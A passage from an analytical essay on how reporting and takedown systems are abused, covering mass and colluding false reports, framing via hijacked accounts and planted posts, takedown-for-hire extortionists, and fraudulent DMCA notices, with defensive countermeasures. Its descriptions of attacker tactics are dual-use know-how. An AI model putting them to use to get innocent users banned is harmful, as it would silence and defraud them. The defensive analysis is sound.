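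Human reviewers fall somewhere in between, because they tend to agree on easy posts and disagree on hard ones. Suppose 98% of innocent posts are so clear that reviewers never get them wrong, and reviewers get the other 2% wrong half the time. The average error rate is still 1%, but a hundred reviews of a randomly chosen innocent post would lead to its removal only about 2% of the time. A borderline post, however, has a 97% chance of being wrongly removed within five reviews. Attackers can choose such posts, and the post about Arabic insults was probably one of them.

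The service should merge all complaints about the same post into one case, however they are worded. An attacker who uses a language model to write a thousand different complaints then opens only one case. The reviewer should check the post against all the rules, so that an attacker cannot get a second review by switching the accusation from nudity to hate speech. A new review is justified if the owner edits the post, the rules change, or somebody supplies evidence that the reviewer could not have seen, such as proof that the woman in a photograph never agreed to its publication.

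But if a post is reviewed only once, a scam that the reviewer wrongly clears stays up despite later honest reports. A scammer could have a friend report his post early, hoping for a lenient reviewer. One remedy is to allow a single reopening, and then remove the post only if two new reviewers both find a violation. If reviewers wrongly condemn 1% of innocent posts and miss 10% of violations, this raises the risk to an innocent post from 1% to 1.01% and cuts the share of violations missed from 10% to 1.9%. It would help less with borderline posts, since reviewers tend to make the same mistakes about them.

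Harassment needs a further exception. Matias and colleagues describe people who receive a wave of insults from many accounts, where no single message shows how bad the attack is. A service that opens a separate case for each message may clear them all, so it should link cases that concern the same victim to let the reviewer see the whole attack.

### What another report is worth

A service can still use the number of merged reports to decide how soon to review a post. Suppose a typical user who sees a post reports it with probability 0.02 if it breaks a rule and 0.0005 if it is innocent. A report is 40 times as likely for a violating post, so each independent report multiplies the odds of a violation by 40. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, one report raises them to 0.04 to 1, a second to 1.6 to 1, and a third to 64 to 1, a probability of over 98%.

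The multiplication is valid only if the reporters decide separately. If three friends always report whatever one of them picks, the second and third reports add no information, and the odds stay at 0.04 to 1. Software therefore can't safely remove a post just because it has received three reports.

A group doesn't have to collude often to ruin the calculation. Suppose its members report posts as typical users do, except that they all report one post in every million, chosen regardless of whether it breaks a rule. Someone who sees 500 posts a day would take more than five years to see a million. The table gives the odds that a post breaks a rule when every member of the group has reported it.

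| Members reporting | If they always decide separately | If they collude on one post in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 to 1 | 0.04 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.009 to 1 |
| 4 | 2,560 to 1 | 0.001 to 1 |

When reporters may be colluding, a third report lowers the probability that a post breaks the rules. Three particular people will so rarely report the same post by chance, even a bad one, that collusion becomes the better explanation.

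Audience size also matters. With the same reporting rates, an innocent post with a million viewers would attract about 500 mistaken reports, and any fixed threshold below that would remove it even without an attack. The service should therefore also count the viewers who did not report the post. Each of them multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.98/0.9995, so about 187 of them cancel out one report.

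Yahoo Answers had a similar problem when judging users. It had suspended only about half of the 1% of users with the most reports against them, partly because people who post more attract more reports. Kayes and colleagues took each user's count of valid reports, subtracted the number expected for someone that active, and ranked users by the difference. Yahoo Answers had suspended about 64% of the top 1% on this measure. Neither measure could identify the 40% of suspended users whom nobody had reported.

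The rates of 0.02 and 0.0005 are illustrative. They imply that 4% of posts with a single report break a rule, which looks low compared with Snap's figures. A service should estimate its own rates for each rule from carefully checked decisions.

### Learning who reports accurately

Some users report much more accurately than others, and a service can learn which ones do. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm called Detective that does this for false news stories. It estimates how often each user flags fake stories and how often they leave genuine ones alone. At the end of each day, it uses both the flags and the decisions not to flag to calculate the probability that each story is fake. It then sends an expert the few stories that, if blocked, would probably spare the most people from seeing false news.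 The expert's verdicts update the estimates for the users who saw those stories. The network blocks a story only if the expert finds it fake, so users' flags alone can't block it.

An algorithm like this can keep relying on a mediocre user with a long record and never gather enough evidence to show that another user is excellent. Detective avoids this by drawing an estimate of each user's reliability at random from the range that the evidence still allows. It therefore sometimes acts on flags from users with short records, and learns from the results.

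Tschiatschek and colleagues tested Detective in a simulation on a real Facebook friendship network of 4,039 people. In the main test, a third of the users were right 90% of the time, a third were right half the time, and a third were spammers who were right only 10% of the time. Detective did almost as well as a hypothetical system that was given a list of the fake stories in advance. It remained effective when spammers were in the majority, while a method that gave everyone the same fixed weight got steadily worse as their share rose. Detective can handle a majority of spammers because it learns to reverse the flags of users who are reliably wrong, which makes those flags as informative as flags from users who are reliably right.

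Real attackers would probably be harder to detect. A sensible one would report honestly for months and lie only about his target, as in the collusion example, so his record would look excellent. *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (2017) describes a similar practice on the Chinese site Dianping, where paid reviewers' accounts have to post many reasonable reviews before they can join a fake-review operation. Detective also assumes that users flag independently, so a coordinated group could mislead it even if the members' individual records were accurate. About 20% of the simulated stories were fake, which is far higher than the share of content that violates the rules on most services.

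A simpler record is easier to audit. If reviewers uphold 30% of reports under some rule, the service can start everyone with an imaginary history of ten reports, three of them upheld, and add real results as they arrive. A newcomer then scores 30%, someone with 18 of 20 reports upheld scores 70%, and someone with none of 20 upheld scores 10%. The starting figure should differ by rule. Otherwise, a Snapchat user who reported only impersonation would seem dishonest compared with one who reported only drugs.

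An attacker can easily build up a record of accurate reports if obvious spam earns full credit, and even more easily by posting the spam from another account. Services can give less credit for violations their software would have caught anyway, count old successes less over time, and cap the weight any record can earn. They should also judge reporters' accuracy by careful review, not by how often they agree with one another. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a study of crowd-sourced labels on misleading posts, describes platforms that infer the right answer from the contributors' own ratings. On such platforms, a large enough group of colluders could make itself look accurate and its honest opponents look unreliable.

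It isn't clear how much services can gain from weighting reports, because few people may be consistently good at reporting. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a 2017 study of LinkedIn by David Freeman, which found that only a small number of users remained good at spotting fake accounts over time. Most people report too seldom to have a useful record.

New reporters include many of the people who most need help. Matias and colleagues describe the typical first-time victim of harassment as shocked, unfamiliar with the process and likely to fill in the form wrongly, sometimes after the harasser has deleted the evidence. If a service ranked her report below those of experienced users, she could be left waiting while it handled their complaints about spam. A newcomer's report should therefore carry average weight, and mistakes in the form should not make it count as a false report.

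Weighting reports can also conflict with what users expect. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 people in the US to try different reporting forms. Participants wanted platforms to stop people from abusing reports to take down acceptable posts. The researchers also argue that a fair system applies the same rules no matter who sends the report. A service can meet both demands by using a reporter's record only to order the review queue, and by not showing reviewers who reported a post or how many people did.

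### Testing for coordination

Two users may be colluding if they report the same posts far more often than chance predicts. If both have seen the same 2,000 posts and each has reported 20 of them, chance predicts an overlap of 20 × 20/2,000, or 0.2 posts. An overlap of ten would be fifty times that. But honest users also overlap because they both report bad posts, so overlap on posts that reviewers later cleared is much better evidence of collusion.

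A service can then reduce the weight of the suspected group. *Fortytwo* (2025), a design for networks of AI models that rank one another's answers, gives a participant full weight until the share of rounds in which one model ranks another highly passes a set threshold, then reduces it exponentially. For user reports, the natural lower limit for the group's combined weight is that of one reporter, since even a coordinated group may have found a real violation.

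Pairwise tests can miss attackers who rarely act together. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) test a different approach on product reviews. Their method first compares a product's ratings over some period with its usual ratings, without looking at who wrote them, and subtracts the difference expected by chance to get a score. It then adds up these scores for each account that took part. An account that keeps turning up when ratings are distorted gets a high total, while an equally busy account that reviews products at ordinary times does not.

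The researchers added artificial attackers to historical Amazon reviews and measured how well the totals separated attackers from real reviewers, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.500 when each attacking account took part only once, and rose to 0.797 as the same manipulated reviews came from fewer, more heavily reused accounts. In a harder test against innocent accounts with identical activity, the score was 0.744, so an innocent account would outrank an attacker about a quarter of the time. That is accurate enough to choose accounts for investigation, but not to punish anyone. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not work against disposable accounts.

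To adapt this to reports, a service could look for posts with an unusual number of reports per thousand views, then check which accounts keep appearing among the reporters. The test on Amazon is encouraging but is not evidence that the method would work on reports, where the data are sparser and people may report a post in a burst for honest reasons. Outsiders can't easily check whether it works, since platforms do not publish who reported what.

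Even a perfect test for coordination could not show whether a group was malicious. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated AI agents on the social network Moltbook, treats coordination as harmless or hostile depending on context. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) combines evidence from content, timing and network links, but states that its method cannot automatically identify which clusters belong to an inauthentic campaign.

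*Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) cites one study of Chinese celebrities' fans who organised mass reports against critics on Weibo, and another of Taylor Swift's fans who reported pornographic deepfakes of her on X. A test for coordination might not distinguish the two groups. A service that counts each group as one reporter and reviews each post once should keep the criticism and remove the deepfakes. Discarding coordinated reports altogether would protect the critics but ignore valid reports of the deepfakes.

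*SybilFence* (2013), a proposal for detecting fake accounts, avoids much of this difficulty by accepting complaints only from people who have received something unwanted, such as spam, from the accused account. This prevents a group of strangers from manufacturing complaints against someone who never contacted them. The rule suits private messages, but it would exclude bystanders and most complaints about public posts. In the WAM! study, 57% of the genuine reports came from someone other than the person harassed. A service could instead accept reports from anyone but give extra weight to those from people the accused account has contacted.

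### Limits on volume and a fast queue for emergencies

Merging stops an attacker from getting a hundred reviews of one post, but he can still report a hundred different posts by the same person. If each review has an independent 1% chance of wrongly removing a post, the chance of at least one wrongful removal is again 63%. The service therefore needs a limit for each target as well as for each reporter. Once reviewers have cleared several of an account's posts during one burst of reports, further reports from the same group should not start a review unless there is separate evidence, such as a high classifier score.

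A service can accept every report and still limit how many new cases one person's reports open in a day, with exceptions for people reporting messages sent to them. This is safer than limiting the number of reports, because someone under attack from fifty accounts has fifty honest reports to make, and a form that stopped working after ten would help her attackers. A better form would let her submit them all together.

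Limits also protect staff. WAM!'s reviewers normally assessed about 30 reports a day, but on their worst day they had 255. If a sudden flood of reports goes into a separate queue with its own reviewers, other cases can continue at the normal pace. Persistent false reporters should get a warning and then lose the ability to start reviews. EU law requires online platforms to take a similar step against people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices. Honest mistakes should not count towards a penalty, or people will stop reporting.

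A single report of a threat to life or child sexual abuse should trigger an immediate review, without any of these calculations, even if the reporter is new or has a poor record. Platforms can act quickly. Snap's median time from a report to enforcement was about one minute overall and three minutes for child sexual exploitation. But platforms must not remove content automatically when they receive such a report, because attackers will learn which accusation gets the quickest response. In the second half of 2025, Snapchat users made 303,137 reports of terrorism and violent extremism, which led to 1,981 enforcement actions under that rule.

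The service also cannot rely on reporters to identify emergencies. WAM! asked reporters whether they feared for their personal safety, and in 18% of genuine reports they said yes. Reviewers disagreed in 30 of those cases, but they found a safety risk in 54 cases where the reporter had not claimed one. A fast queue that depended on the reporter's answer would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the cases that WAM! considered dangerous. Software or a trained person should briefly check every new case for signs of danger, whichever category the reporter chose.

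## Framing a target: impersonation, hijacked accounts and planted content

Limits on reports protect an innocent target only if the reviewer sees genuine evidence. In a framing attack, the attacker supplies the evidence as well as the accusation. If an intruder gets into the knife shop's account and advertises illegal weapons, a reviewer is right to remove the advertisement, but the service makes a mistake if it bans the shop for it. A more accurate classifier would not prevent this mistake, because the advertisement does break the rules.

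### A copy that accuses the original

To judge an impersonation complaint, a service has to decide which of two similar profiles is real. Impersonation was among the most common accusations made by the Vietnamese network that Meta removed in 2021. Its operators often changed the name and gender of their fake accounts to resemble a target, according to the passages of Meta's full report quoted in Hack Liberty's *Incident I00082*.

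An account's edit history will often show that it is a copy. The real profile has usually had the same name and face for years, and some of its followers knew the owner before the dispute. The copy took its name and photographs recently, perhaps all on one day, and its older posts and followers may relate to someone else. The complaint also tends to arrive soon after the change.

A verification badge shows only that the service once checked who held the account, so it can mislead moderators in an impersonation dispute. According to a 2023 ProPublica investigation, a takedown seller known as OBN claimed to win these disputes by using a verified account altered to resemble his target's. If an account's name and photograph have changed since it was verified, the badge should not count as evidence of identity until the service checks again.

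Some attackers have convinced a service that the target is dead. Instagram can lock a dead user's account and mark it as a memorial. In 2021 it did this for about an hour to the account of its own head, Adam Mosseri, and two people in the banning business, OBN among them, took credit. Global Voices' *Concerted attacks against Bangladeshi activists on Facebook* (2022) reports that the Bangladeshi blogger Asaduzzaman Noor lost access to his public page in January 2022 after it became a memorial, which he blamed on a group of hackers. A service can check a claim that someone has died more easily than most other accusations. If someone has just logged in from the owner's usual phone, the service should try to contact the owner before locking the account.

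### Hijacked accounts

ProPublica found that OBN sometimes hacked into accounts and posted offensive material from them. *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam* (Gleicher and Dvilyanski, 2020) describes how two Bangladeshi non-profits, Don's Team and the Crime Research and Analysis Foundation, targeted activists, journalists and religious minorities. The groups reported people for invented violations, including nudity and terrorism, and broke into accounts and Pages. At least once, they took over a Page administrator's account, removed the other administrators and disabled the Page.

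SecurityWeek reported that the groups also used hacked accounts to break Facebook's rules so that Facebook would disable those accounts. Gleicher and Dvilyanski do not mention this tactic. They say the groups used hacked accounts for their own purposes, such as amplifying their content, so the case is better evidence of hacking alongside false reports than of planted violations.

Most hijackers probably want money and don't care whether the owner is later banned. *How to recover your disabled Facebook account after a hack*, a guide on a security company's site, attributes most bans after a hack to the intruder's use of the account, such as sending scam links or misusing its advertising. Jason Keilman, who sells hearing aids in Michigan, says hackers got into his account twice in four days and stole $950. Facebook then permanently banned him over an accusation of what ClickOnDetroit's *Hacked,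 robbed, then banned* (2026) calls "one of the most horrific crimes imaginable". The thieves may not have cared whether he was banned. *Isgur v. Meta* (2024), a proposed class action, alleges that hackers posted inappropriate content from other people's accounts and that Meta failed to help owners who were locked out.

In either kind of hijacking, the hijacker typically logs in from a new device or country, changes the password or email address, and then posts material unlike anything the account has published before. Meanwhile, the owner may be trying and failing to log in from their usual phone.

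The speed of the first report can help distinguish framing from theft. A thief wants the account to stay up while he uses it, but someone framing the owner needs the service to notice the violation. A report that arrives within a minute of the post, from an account that does not follow the victim, therefore suggests framing but doesn't prove it, since a stranger can come across a bad post quickly by chance.

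### Content planted in a group or page

People who run a group or page can lose it because of what others post there. In May 2019 Facebook said it had removed several groups over posts that broke its rules, then discovered that people had made those posts to sabotage the groups. It said it was working to restore the groups.

In such a case, an investigator would look first at the poster. He may have joined days earlier, along with several others, and never taken part in a discussion. The material may be unrelated to the group's subject. If the same file or the same newcomers appear in other groups shortly before those groups are reported, sabotage becomes a much more likely explanation than an ordinary bad member.

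The administrators' behaviour matters too. If they removed the post within an hour of waking up, the group has done what the service asks, but administrators who approved the post or joined in the comments share responsibility for it, even if an enemy wrote it.

### Bogus clicks and unwanted praise

Advertising networks and marketplaces often assume that whoever benefits from fraud is responsible for it, such as a website owner who earns money from fake clicks or a seller whose product's rating rises because of fake reviews. Someone can therefore frame a business by generating fake clicks or favorable reviews for it.

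Google pays website owners for clicks on the advertisements they carry, and suspends owners whose clicks come from bots. In *Pay Up, Or We'll Make Google Ban Your Ads* (2020), the security journalist Brian Krebs described an email demanding $5,000 in bitcoin from a website owner. If he refused, the sender would flood his advertisements with bot traffic until Google suspended him. The owner thought the threat was empty, but noticed that Google had detected much more invalid traffic on his site over the previous month. Google told Krebs that such sabotage was extremely rare and that it had safeguards against it. Google has far better data than outsiders, but its count leaves out any sabotage it doesn't recognise.

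Josh Dzieza wrote in The Verge's *Prime and Punishment* (2018) that a rival had framed Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon. One morning Plansky found 16 new five-star reviews, many of which seemed to describe a different scope. He reported them to Amazon, and most of them disappeared. Two weeks later Amazon banned him for manipulating reviews.

Amazon was right that the reviews were fake, but wrong about who was behind them. Plansky's own complaint should have made it hesitate, since few people who buy fake reviews then report them. (A careful cheat might do so as cover, but he would be giving up the reviews he had paid for.)

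A platform can reduce the damage by deleting the fake reviews or refusing to pay for the fraudulent clicks, without penalising the account that benefits. It can reserve bans for cases where evidence shows that the owner arranged the fraud, such as a payment to the reviewers. But if a dishonest seller loses only the fake reviews, he has little reason to stop buying them. A sensible compromise is to investigate sellers who repeatedly benefit, though a determined rival can also frame the same seller repeatedly.

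### Two takedown businesses

Rivals no longer need to know how to do any of this, because they can pay someone else to do it. ProPublica found jilted lovers, jealous friends and business rivals among OBN's customers. He advertised on the messaging app Telegram from August 2021 and wrote that he had made "about $300k just off banning and unbanning pages", a figure no one has verified.

After getting an account banned, OBN often offered to restore it for as much as $5,000. If the victim paid, OBN might get the account banned again and demand more, until the victim ran out of money or refused. One former adult performer sued Meta over the loss of her account, which had 2.8 million followers. Her suit includes screenshots in which OBN said someone had paid him $3,000 to ban her. She paid him $3,000 to get the account back, but he never restored it.

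Kay Jenkins, a Miami estate agent and model, repeatedly lost and regained her accounts for more than a year. In late 2021 an acquaintance admitted that she had asked OBN to ban Jenkins. She agreed to ask him to reverse it, and the accounts soon came back. Jenkins's main account went down again when the two women fell out, and returned in mid-2022. In September OBN offered to get her a verification badge, and she refused. He threatened to ruin her, and two days later Meta suspended the account.

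Jenkins then paid OBN $5,000, but her account was restored only briefly. She next approached a man she believed was OBN's contact inside Instagram and paid him $4,000. Her account came back for four days before Meta suspended it again, and she sent another $4,000. The contact was OBN himself, impersonating a real Meta employee. ProPublica matched the cryptocurrency wallet to one OBN had used elsewhere, and traced the supposed European employee to a mobile phone in Las Vegas.

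A Meta spokesperson acknowledged OBN's short-term success in getting accounts removed, but said that he mostly scammed people by falsely claiming he could ban and restore accounts. Both claims could be true. More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers between them, told ProPublica that they had lost accounts shortly after he threatened them. Because these threats came before the removals, they are much better evidence of his involvement than later boasts would be. Even so, his failed threats probably went unreported, and many of his targets posted material close to Instagram's limits on nudity, so some of the removals may have been correct.

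The evidence that OBN could restore accounts is weaker. He boasted of bribing Meta employees, but ProPublica could not identify any who had taken his money. He may not have needed their help. If Meta was going to reverse a wrongful ban on appeal, he could demand payment while the appeal was pending and take credit when it succeeded.

OBN also claimed to have framed one target without using the reporting system. He told the marketer Joey Hickson that another hacker had set up Instagram accounts containing invented accusations against him and sent them to a lawyer at a firm working for Meta. OBN evidently had some inside information, because he taunted Hickson about a cease-and-desist letter before Hickson knew it had arrived. He then offered to have the ban reversed for $15,000. But Meta maintains that Hickson's accounts broke its rules, so the invented accusations may have made no difference.

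ProPublica traced payments meant for OBN to the bank account of a Las Vegas man, who denied being OBN and said he had received the money as a favour. Meta banned the man from its platforms, and OBN announced that he would stop selling bans.

Idriss Qibaa, also of Las Vegas, ran a similar business called Unlocked 4 Life. According to 404 Media's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*, he said on a podcast in January 2024 that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep their accounts, and that he made over $600,000 a month. That would be about $3,000 a month per person, but his business advertised a "protection" service for $750 a year, which would bring in only $12,500 a month from 200 customers. He privately extorted a much larger sum in at least one case and may have done so in others, but the monthly total is still only his own claim.

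Meta's lawsuit against him contains better evidence that he could get accounts removed. In November 2023 he submitted a false report, or had someone submit it, and Meta disabled the target's account that day and restored it the next. In April 2024 another false report led Meta to disable a second account, which it restored within hours. These allegations appear in a magistrate judge's August 2025 recommendation in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Qibaa* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). The judge had to accept them as true because Qibaa never responded to the suit. But Meta had little reason to invent two mistakes of its own, and the allegations suggest that one well-aimed report can get an account disabled, where OBN's customers might have expected to need hundreds.

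The second removal came eleven weeks after Meta ordered Qibaa to stop and disabled all the accounts it could link to him. Banning a takedown seller from a platform evidently doesn't stop him from reporting people on it.

Qibaa pleaded guilty in February 2025 to one count of extortion, two of money laundering, one of stalking and two of sending threats to injure across state lines. The court sentenced him to 36 months in prison, a $75,000 fine and $200,000 in restitution, according to *Las Vegas Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nevada, 2025). The extortion involved threatening force to obtain $200,000 from one victim, and he threatened in text messages to kill people and their relatives. None of the convictions was for filing false reports or getting accounts banned. 404 Media noted in *Scammer Allegedly Makes $600,000 a Month Holding Instagram Accounts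 Hostage* that the earlier criminal complaint did not explain how he locked people out. Keeping a takedown seller's threats and payment demands would therefore help anyone who wants him prosecuted.

Those demands can also help investigators identify who caused a ban. Some Instagram users received offers of help immediately after losing their accounts, and the account that had reported them often followed the one offering help, according to TechYes' *Instagram banned accounts business impersonation*, which draws on reporting by Motherboard. The business has continued since Qibaa's arrest. In September 2026 extortionists were using false copyright complaints to get Instagram accounts suspended (Malwarebytes, *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment*, 2026). One victim with more than 1.5 million followers paid $50 to recover his account (The News International,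 *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam*, 2026).

### Defences and what they cost

In an impersonation dispute, a service should compare what the two accounts have done over time as well as when they were created. The 575,000 dormant accounts from Pakistan, for example, had almost no posts or connections, so software that looks for suspicious behaviour had little to examine. Meta found them partly because whoever made them had created them in bursts and generated supposedly Hindi names without regard for how the language works.

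A person's real account may be newer than a fake one. A singer who joins a service late may find that an impostor has been posting under her name for years, and an exile who lost her first account to a false report will have only a new one. The service could settle such cases by asking for identity documents, but an activist hiding from her government may reasonably refuse to send them. The service should offer another way to prove identity, such as a message from a website she is known to control.

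**Treating a recent login change as a reason for doubt.** Suppose that in a given month, one in 10,000 long-standing account owners posts something seriously forbidden, while hijackers take over one in 1,000 accounts and post such material from 5% of those, or one in 20,000 of all accounts. When such material appears, the chance that a hijacker posted it is then one in three, before anyone looks at the login records.

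Now suppose that every hijacking involves a login from a new device shortly beforehand, but only 2% of owners who break the rules themselves have such a login. If the account has one, the odds are 25 to 1 in favour of a hijacking, a probability of about 96%. These rates are invented, but they show why a service should check the login history before it bans anyone.

The check would become less useful once offenders learned about it. If half of them logged in from a borrowed phone before posting, the chance that a new login meant a hijacking would fall to about 50%. A new login should therefore delay the penalty but not cancel it. The service can hide the post, block new posts and contact the owner through an address on file before the new login. It should record a strike only after investigating who controlled the account.

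Hijackings are frequent enough to justify the work. One hack in 2026 affected more than 20,000 Instagram users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram hack impacted more than 20,000 users*). But unusual access can be innocent. In November 2026 a South Carolina business owner, Joe Thomas, sued Meta after it disabled his company's Facebook pages. He had given Meta's own AI agent, Muse, access to them, and Meta's moderation system flagged the agent as a suspected hacker, according to *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a 404 Media story. Thomas says he lost at least $25,000 worth of work and is seeking $75,000. Blocking new posts while leaving the existing pages visible would have done less harm. Services could also let owners register an agent in advance, so that its first login doesn't look like a break-in.

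**Separating the poster from the owner.** A service can remove a planted post and penalise whoever wrote it without penalising the group. An administrator could exploit this by posting banned material from a second account and denying responsibility. Moderators can check whether the accounts are technically linked and whether the administrators acted once they knew about the post. A volunteer who checks her group twice a week should get longer to act than a company with paid staff. If the material could cause immediate harm, the service can hide the whole group while it decides, provided it can restore the group intact.

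**Delaying irreversible deletion.** According to Meta's *Account Integrity*, Meta normally considers an account's past violations when it chooses a penalty, but it may disable an account for violations that pose severe safety risks. Someone with ten years of good behaviour may therefore lose their account over one planted post. Immediate suspension can still be right, because the accusation might be true and the danger real, but permanent deletion is much harder to justify at that point.

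Meta gives users 180 days to appeal a suspension before it permanently disables the account, according to the same guide to recovering hacked accounts. That is long enough for most people, but a hijacker who has changed the account's email address may receive the suspension notice. The appeal period should start only when the service has reached the owner through older contact details, and should pause while the service investigates a claim of hacking.

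Keeping suspended accounts has drawbacks. The service may have to store illegal material under tight restrictions, and it will hold personal data that some users would rather it deleted. Keeping an account also doesn't replace the income its owner loses during the suspension. Jenkins had been earning $15,000 to $20,000 a month with the help of her Instagram following, so even a suspension that Meta later reversed could cost her more than the $5,000 OBN charged to end it. Some victims will keep paying as long as waiting could cost them more than the fee.

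## False copyright claims and other legal notices

A single copyright notice can get a post removed, without mass reporting or a hijacked account. Under US law, a host that promptly takes down the material owes no damages for its user's infringement. A host that ignores the notice loses that protection, and courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. If a competitor claims to own the knife shop's photograph, the platform gains little by leaving it up and may risk large damages.

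When the claim is false, the threat is weaker than it looks, because the claimant would still have to prove in court that he owns the photograph and that the host is responsible for its use. But the host rarely knows that a claim is false, and finding out usually costs more than removing the photograph.

### The US procedure

Section 512 of the US copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), sets out four steps:

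1. The claimant sends a signed notice that identifies the work and the alleged copy. He states that the notice is accurate and that he believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. The penalty of perjury applies only to his statement that he acts for the copyright owner.
2. The host removes the material "expeditiously", which the statute does not define, and tells the user. It often records a strike as well, because section 512 protects only hosts that have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.
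3. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury that she believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake. She must give her name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, even if she lives abroad, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains.
4. The host passes the counter-notice to the claimant. It restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant files a lawsuit first.

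An innocent user who replies to a false copyright claim within the hour can still lose her post for two weeks. She also has to send her home address to the person who filed the claim, which an exiled journalist may reasonably refuse to do.

Many counter-notices never reach the claimant. Loren (2011) argued that hosts' practices made counter-notices hard to use, and more recent figures suggest that this is still a problem. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded 21% of counter-notices to the claimant and rejected 76%. Some of the rejected ones had no merit, such as those from people who thought that crediting the owner was the same as having permission. Others lacked a required detail such as an address, and some of those users may have had the right to post the video.

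Search results have even less protection, because the deadline for restoration covers only material that a host stores for its users. A search engine that has removed a link has no fixed date for putting it back. In June 2026 a story critical of the casino marketing company Clickout Media disappeared from Google's results. Press Gazette, the trade publication for journalists that ran the story, got it back after a few days, according to Waugh (2026) in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*. The Helsinki Times (2026) says false notices hid some of its articles from Google Search for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue.

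### Why the penalty rarely deters

Under Section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement is liable for the resulting damages, including legal fees. The best-known Section 512(f) case, *Lenz v. Universal*, shows how hard the provision is to use.

In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal sent YouTube a notice, and YouTube removed the video. Lenz got it back with a counter-notice and sued Universal. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that copyright owners must consider fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence, before they send a notice. But it also held that a sincere belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. Someone suing under section 512(f) therefore has to prove what the sender believed. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018.

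That standard protects careless copyright owners more than outright frauds. Someone who invents a company and claims copyright in a competitor's photograph knows he is lying, so it does not protect him. But his victim still has to find him, and then pay a lawyer more than two weeks of lost sales were worth.

Some plaintiffs do win, though often against a defendant who never appears in court. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* describes a 2024 case against a singer who contributed three seconds of vocals to a song. She asked the label to take her name off the credits, and when it refused, she sent notices claiming to own the song. The label won by default, and she may never have known about the lawsuit. Criminal penalties seem to deter even less. The media researcher Courtney Radsch told Waugh that, as far as she could tell, nobody had enforced them in any of the cases where journalists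 were targeted with false notices.

### How much abuse YouTube finds

Anyone can send YouTube a copyright notice through a public web form. YouTube also runs Content ID, which compares every upload with files supplied by approved rights holders. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video or take its advertising income. YouTube's help page *Learn about copyright claims* explains that a Content ID claim is not a legal notice and does not bring a strike. The claimant can still send a legal notice later.

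The 2025 figures come from YouTube's latest copyright transparency report, as summarised in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| | Public web form | Content ID |
|---|---|---|
| Rights holders using it | 295,531 | 4,454 |
| Removals or claims | About 2.7 million removals | 2.5 billion claims |
| Share that uploaders challenged | 9.9% | 0.51% |
| Evidence of bad claims | YouTube judged over 6% of requests likely false | Uploaders won 67% of disputes |

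(The 2.7 million is an estimate from the roughly 267,000 counter-notices, which were 9.9% of removals.)

The 6% figure covers only false claims that YouTube's reviewers caught. In the second half of 2023, the reviewers rejected 6.2% of web-form requests as abuse and another 6.5% as invalid, and removed the video in 86% of cases. If those proportions still held in 2025, people used the form that year to make false claims against around 190,000 videos. YouTube describes four common types of abuser: impersonators, competitors, people trying to suppress criticism, and "backdaters" who pretend to have published first.

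A won Content ID dispute is weaker evidence of abuse, because it means only that the claimant released the claim or failed to answer within 30 days. But the 99.5% of claims that nobody disputed were not all correct. Rights holders chose to take the advertising income in over 90% of claims, so the video usually stayed up, and an uploader who earned little from it had little reason to object. The claimant also makes the first decision on a dispute. Uploaders who lost at that stage and then appealed won 75% of the time, although probably only the most confident appealed.

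Content ID can also spread honest mistakes quickly. A news channel once uploaded a broadcast containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own.

YouTube limits Content ID to approved partners partly to prevent abuse, but a partner may let its customers use it. In 2026 a customer of the music distributor Vydia used its access to claim videos by the folk singer Murphy Campbell. Vydia released the claims and banned the customer, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026).

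Samantha Shokin had more trouble getting a false claim reversed. In October 2026 Media Nov Records, a year-old company that posts AI-generated videos to YouTube in bulk, claimed her five-year-old recording of a Bulgarian folk song. The song is in the public domain, so anyone may record it, but the company had no right to her performance. YouTube removed the video, gave her a strike and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). She told Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, that she could not reach a human. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from Gault's outlet, 404 Media.

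Media Nov's software may have confused two recordings of the same song, so the claim could have begun as an error. The company was still at fault for ignoring her objections. It said it dropped the claim because the video had no views, but the video had 125,000.

### Fake claims against T-shirt shops

In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, for sending fraudulent copyright notices (Google, 2023). The company accused them of creating at least 65 Google accounts and using them to file notices against more than 117,000 web addresses belonging to other people. Many of the addresses belonged to shops selling T-shirts similar to the men's, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). If Google removed a competitor's page from its results, shoppers would be more likely to find the men's pages.

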